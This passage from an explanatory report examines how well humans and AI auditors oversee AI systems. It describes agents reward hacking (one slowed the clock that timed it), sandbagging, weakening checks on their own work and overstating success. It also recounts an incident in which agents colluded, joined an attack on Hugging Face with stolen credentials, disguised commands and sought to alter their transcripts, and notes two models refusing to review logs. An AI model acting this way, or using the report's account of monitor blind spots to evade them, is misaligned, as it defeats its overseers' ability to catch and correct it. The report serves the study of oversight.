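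Offering several answers did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer to a question about lying was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so its reasons may have swayed them.

Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had randomly assigned people to the three conditions, so differences between the participants could explain part of the fall. They also counted errors in answers the models gave separately, which could differ from the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy on one set of these questions by 26 percentage points.

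Although people working alone were less accurate overall than Gemini, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight sets of questions. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the people could have been right 78.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried to choose between people and models using measures such as how confident each side was. Across the 260 combinations they tested, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points less accuracy than the better side alone.

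### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer may notice an error and still not correct it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including errors the researchers had planted. They caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

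AI help works better in some tasks than in others. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool for checking the paperwork in debt cases where the person being sued has not responded. The tool cited the passages that supported its conclusions. People who used it made 62% fewer errors about how much the debtor owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked 24% to 34% faster.

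A reviewer can compare a cited passage with the tool's conclusion in seconds, but has nothing to look up when given an argument about which reply a user would prefer. In support of this explanation, Shi and colleagues mention earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

### Does training teach models to mislead people?

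Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people are likely to rate highly. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this training made models' mistakes more convincing, which makes reviewers' jobs harder. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers from models before and after the training. The trained models were no better at answering questions about a text or writing programs, but the rate at which people accepted their wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

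Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs in the experiments, which they say made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the full critique, they point out that the reward for programming depended on passing only the two easiest tests for each problem, so a program could earn the full reward and still fail on harder inputs, regardless of what people thought of it. They corrected one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim.

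The critics concede in their forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that their evidence is not comprehensive. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human ratings makes models more misleading, but the critique does not show that such training is harmless. OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, remains a clear example of a system exploiting its raters.

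### AI auditors and the logs of AI agents

An AI agent can work for hours and leave a log of its actions, and often its reasoning, that is too long for anyone to read closely. Developers increasingly have other AI models read these logs and flag suspicious ones for people to check.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built a collection of logs to measure how well this works. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 logs from 21 models working on software and research tasks. It covers two main kinds of misbehaviour:

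- Reward hacking is getting a good score by exploiting a task or its scoring in a way the designers did not intend. One agent that was supposed to make a program faster instead slowed the clock that timed it.
- Sandbagging is deliberately performing worse than one could. For example, an agent might make a subtle mistake on purpose while decoding a password, so that it seems less capable than it is.

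METR had AI auditors score each log for suspicious behaviour and set the flagging threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate, which was about as many false alarms as its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. They sometimes missed obvious cases. An auditor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the log with the slowed clock a suspicion score of zero and reported that nobody had tampered with the timing.

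In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

The logs were at least a year old, so the newest auditors were checking models weaker than themselves. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well weak overseers can check strong systems.

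The newer auditors were hardly better at catching sandbagging, possibly because it can leave little trace in an agent's actions. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from its auditors, the auditors became worse at detecting sandbagging but stayed about as good at detecting reward hacking, which usually shows in the code.

The sandbagging was also partly artificial, because METR had told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and then used another model to remove mentions of those instructions from the logs. METR warns that real sandbagging could be much subtler and that a single log may contain no sign of it. An agent that imitates a weaker model well might look exactly like one.

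### What a flag is worth

Suppose an AI auditor reads 100,000 logs with the same rates as the report's first example of false alarms: 1% of the logs are bad, the catch rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad logs | 800 | 200 |
| Good logs | 4,950 | 94,050 |

As before, only about one flag in seven is correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each of the 5,750 flags, the work takes about 960 hours, or 24 working weeks, and 200 bad logs still go undiscovered. Reading every log at the same speed would take over 16,000 hours, so the auditor saves most of the reviewing time.

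The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. METR's collection cannot show how common it is, because METR searched for bad logs and created many of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% included a severe case of an agent overstating its success. Both rates were 0.1% or less in sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce.

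About one flag in four is correct if 2% of logs are bad, but only about one in 63 is correct if 0.1% are bad. Reviewers who find 62 false alarms for every real problem may start to dismiss flags without reading them properly.

Human error reduces the catch rate further. Suppose the people checking the 5,750 flags perform like the experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They would confirm 352 of the 800 bad logs and wrongly confirm 495 good ones. The two stages together would catch only 35% of the bad logs, down from 80% for the auditor alone. The result could be better if the auditor showed people where to look, or worse if people had trouble with the same logs as the auditor.

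The case for lowering the auditor's threshold and checking more flags depends on how much harm each missed error would do, as in the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on their ability to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score them.

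METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, too much to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits, or about $300 per transcript. According to Hall and Thompson, OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

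The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect they missed other errors.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that read this transcript did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that, since other agents had approved the change, the first analyst had made the behaviour sound too serious.

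Another worry was that GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not notice the analysts lying, but were not confident they would have. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had successfully disguised one command as another, though the investigators found only small tests of this technique.

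Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood Research, later wrote that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied. People were therefore supervising strong systems through overseers of similar strength. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that without AI nobody could have done such an investigation in the time available.

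Some of the investigators' main findings depend more on the analysts than others do. A person can confirm that one agent asked another for help cheating by reading the message. Judging how typical such messages were, or what agents were trying to achieve across 1,300 transcripts, requires much more trust in whoever selected and summarized the evidence.

### Testing the investigators

*How good are slop-vestigators* tested AI analysts on a similar incident, in which OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Human researchers had published a report on the incident. Twelve AI models received the wiki's records and had up to two hours to write their own reports. Their scores depended mainly on how many of the human report's findings they included.

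The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% when it had two hours. The rules of the test explain part of the gap. The AI reports could have at most 3,000 words, while the relevant part of the human report had about 9,000. When the researchers allowed some of the models 5,000 words, scores rose by about three percentage points on average. A model would also have got no credit for finding something true that the human report left out.

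OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. They were also reluctant when the researchers changed the records to point to Anthropic, which suggests they weren't trying to protect OpenAI. An investigator who used only these models might have missed the agents' origin, the most important fact about the incident.

People can catch some of what an automated auditor misses by reading a small selection of transcripts themselves. When Anthropic tested its audit on three models that sabotaged their work, the automated auditor exposed only one on its own. A person exposed the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning.

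### Measuring how common a fault is

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can be accurate even if many individual flags are wrong, as long as the overseer knows how often the auditor makes each kind of mistake. If f is the share of logs flagged, c is the catch rate and a is the false-alarm rate, then the share of bad logs is:

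(f − a) / (c − a)

In the example with 100,000 logs, f is 5.75%, which gives 0.75% / 75%, or 1%. This is correct, even though six in seven flags are wrong and the auditor missed 200 bad logs.

The formula is sensitive to small mistakes when the fault is rare. If the false-alarm rate is really 5.5% but the overseer believes it is 5%, the same calculation gives a share of bad logs of about 1.7%. Comparisons between models are less sensitive to this mistake. If two models each produce 100,000 logs and one gets 1,500 more flags, it has about 2,000 more bad logs, even if the overseer is slightly wrong about the false-alarm rate. This assumes the rate is the same for both models, which may not be true if one writes in a way that looks more suspicious to the auditor.

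People can also estimate the rate of bad logs by reading a random sample. If they judge each log correctly, reading 5,000 of the 100,000 will usually give an estimate between 0.7% and 1.3%. That is precise enough for a developer to tell whether a new model misbehaves far more often than the last one, with a twentieth of the work of reading every log. But the sample will contain only about 50 of the 1,000 bad logs, so it will probably miss any particular agent that has stolen a password.

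Checking a sample of logs may also discourage misbehaviour in the logs that nobody reads. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) finds that rare audits can deter AI agents if the agents can't predict which logs someone will check and can't erase the evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face attack expected a model to read their transcripts, and many responded by looking for ways to alter them.
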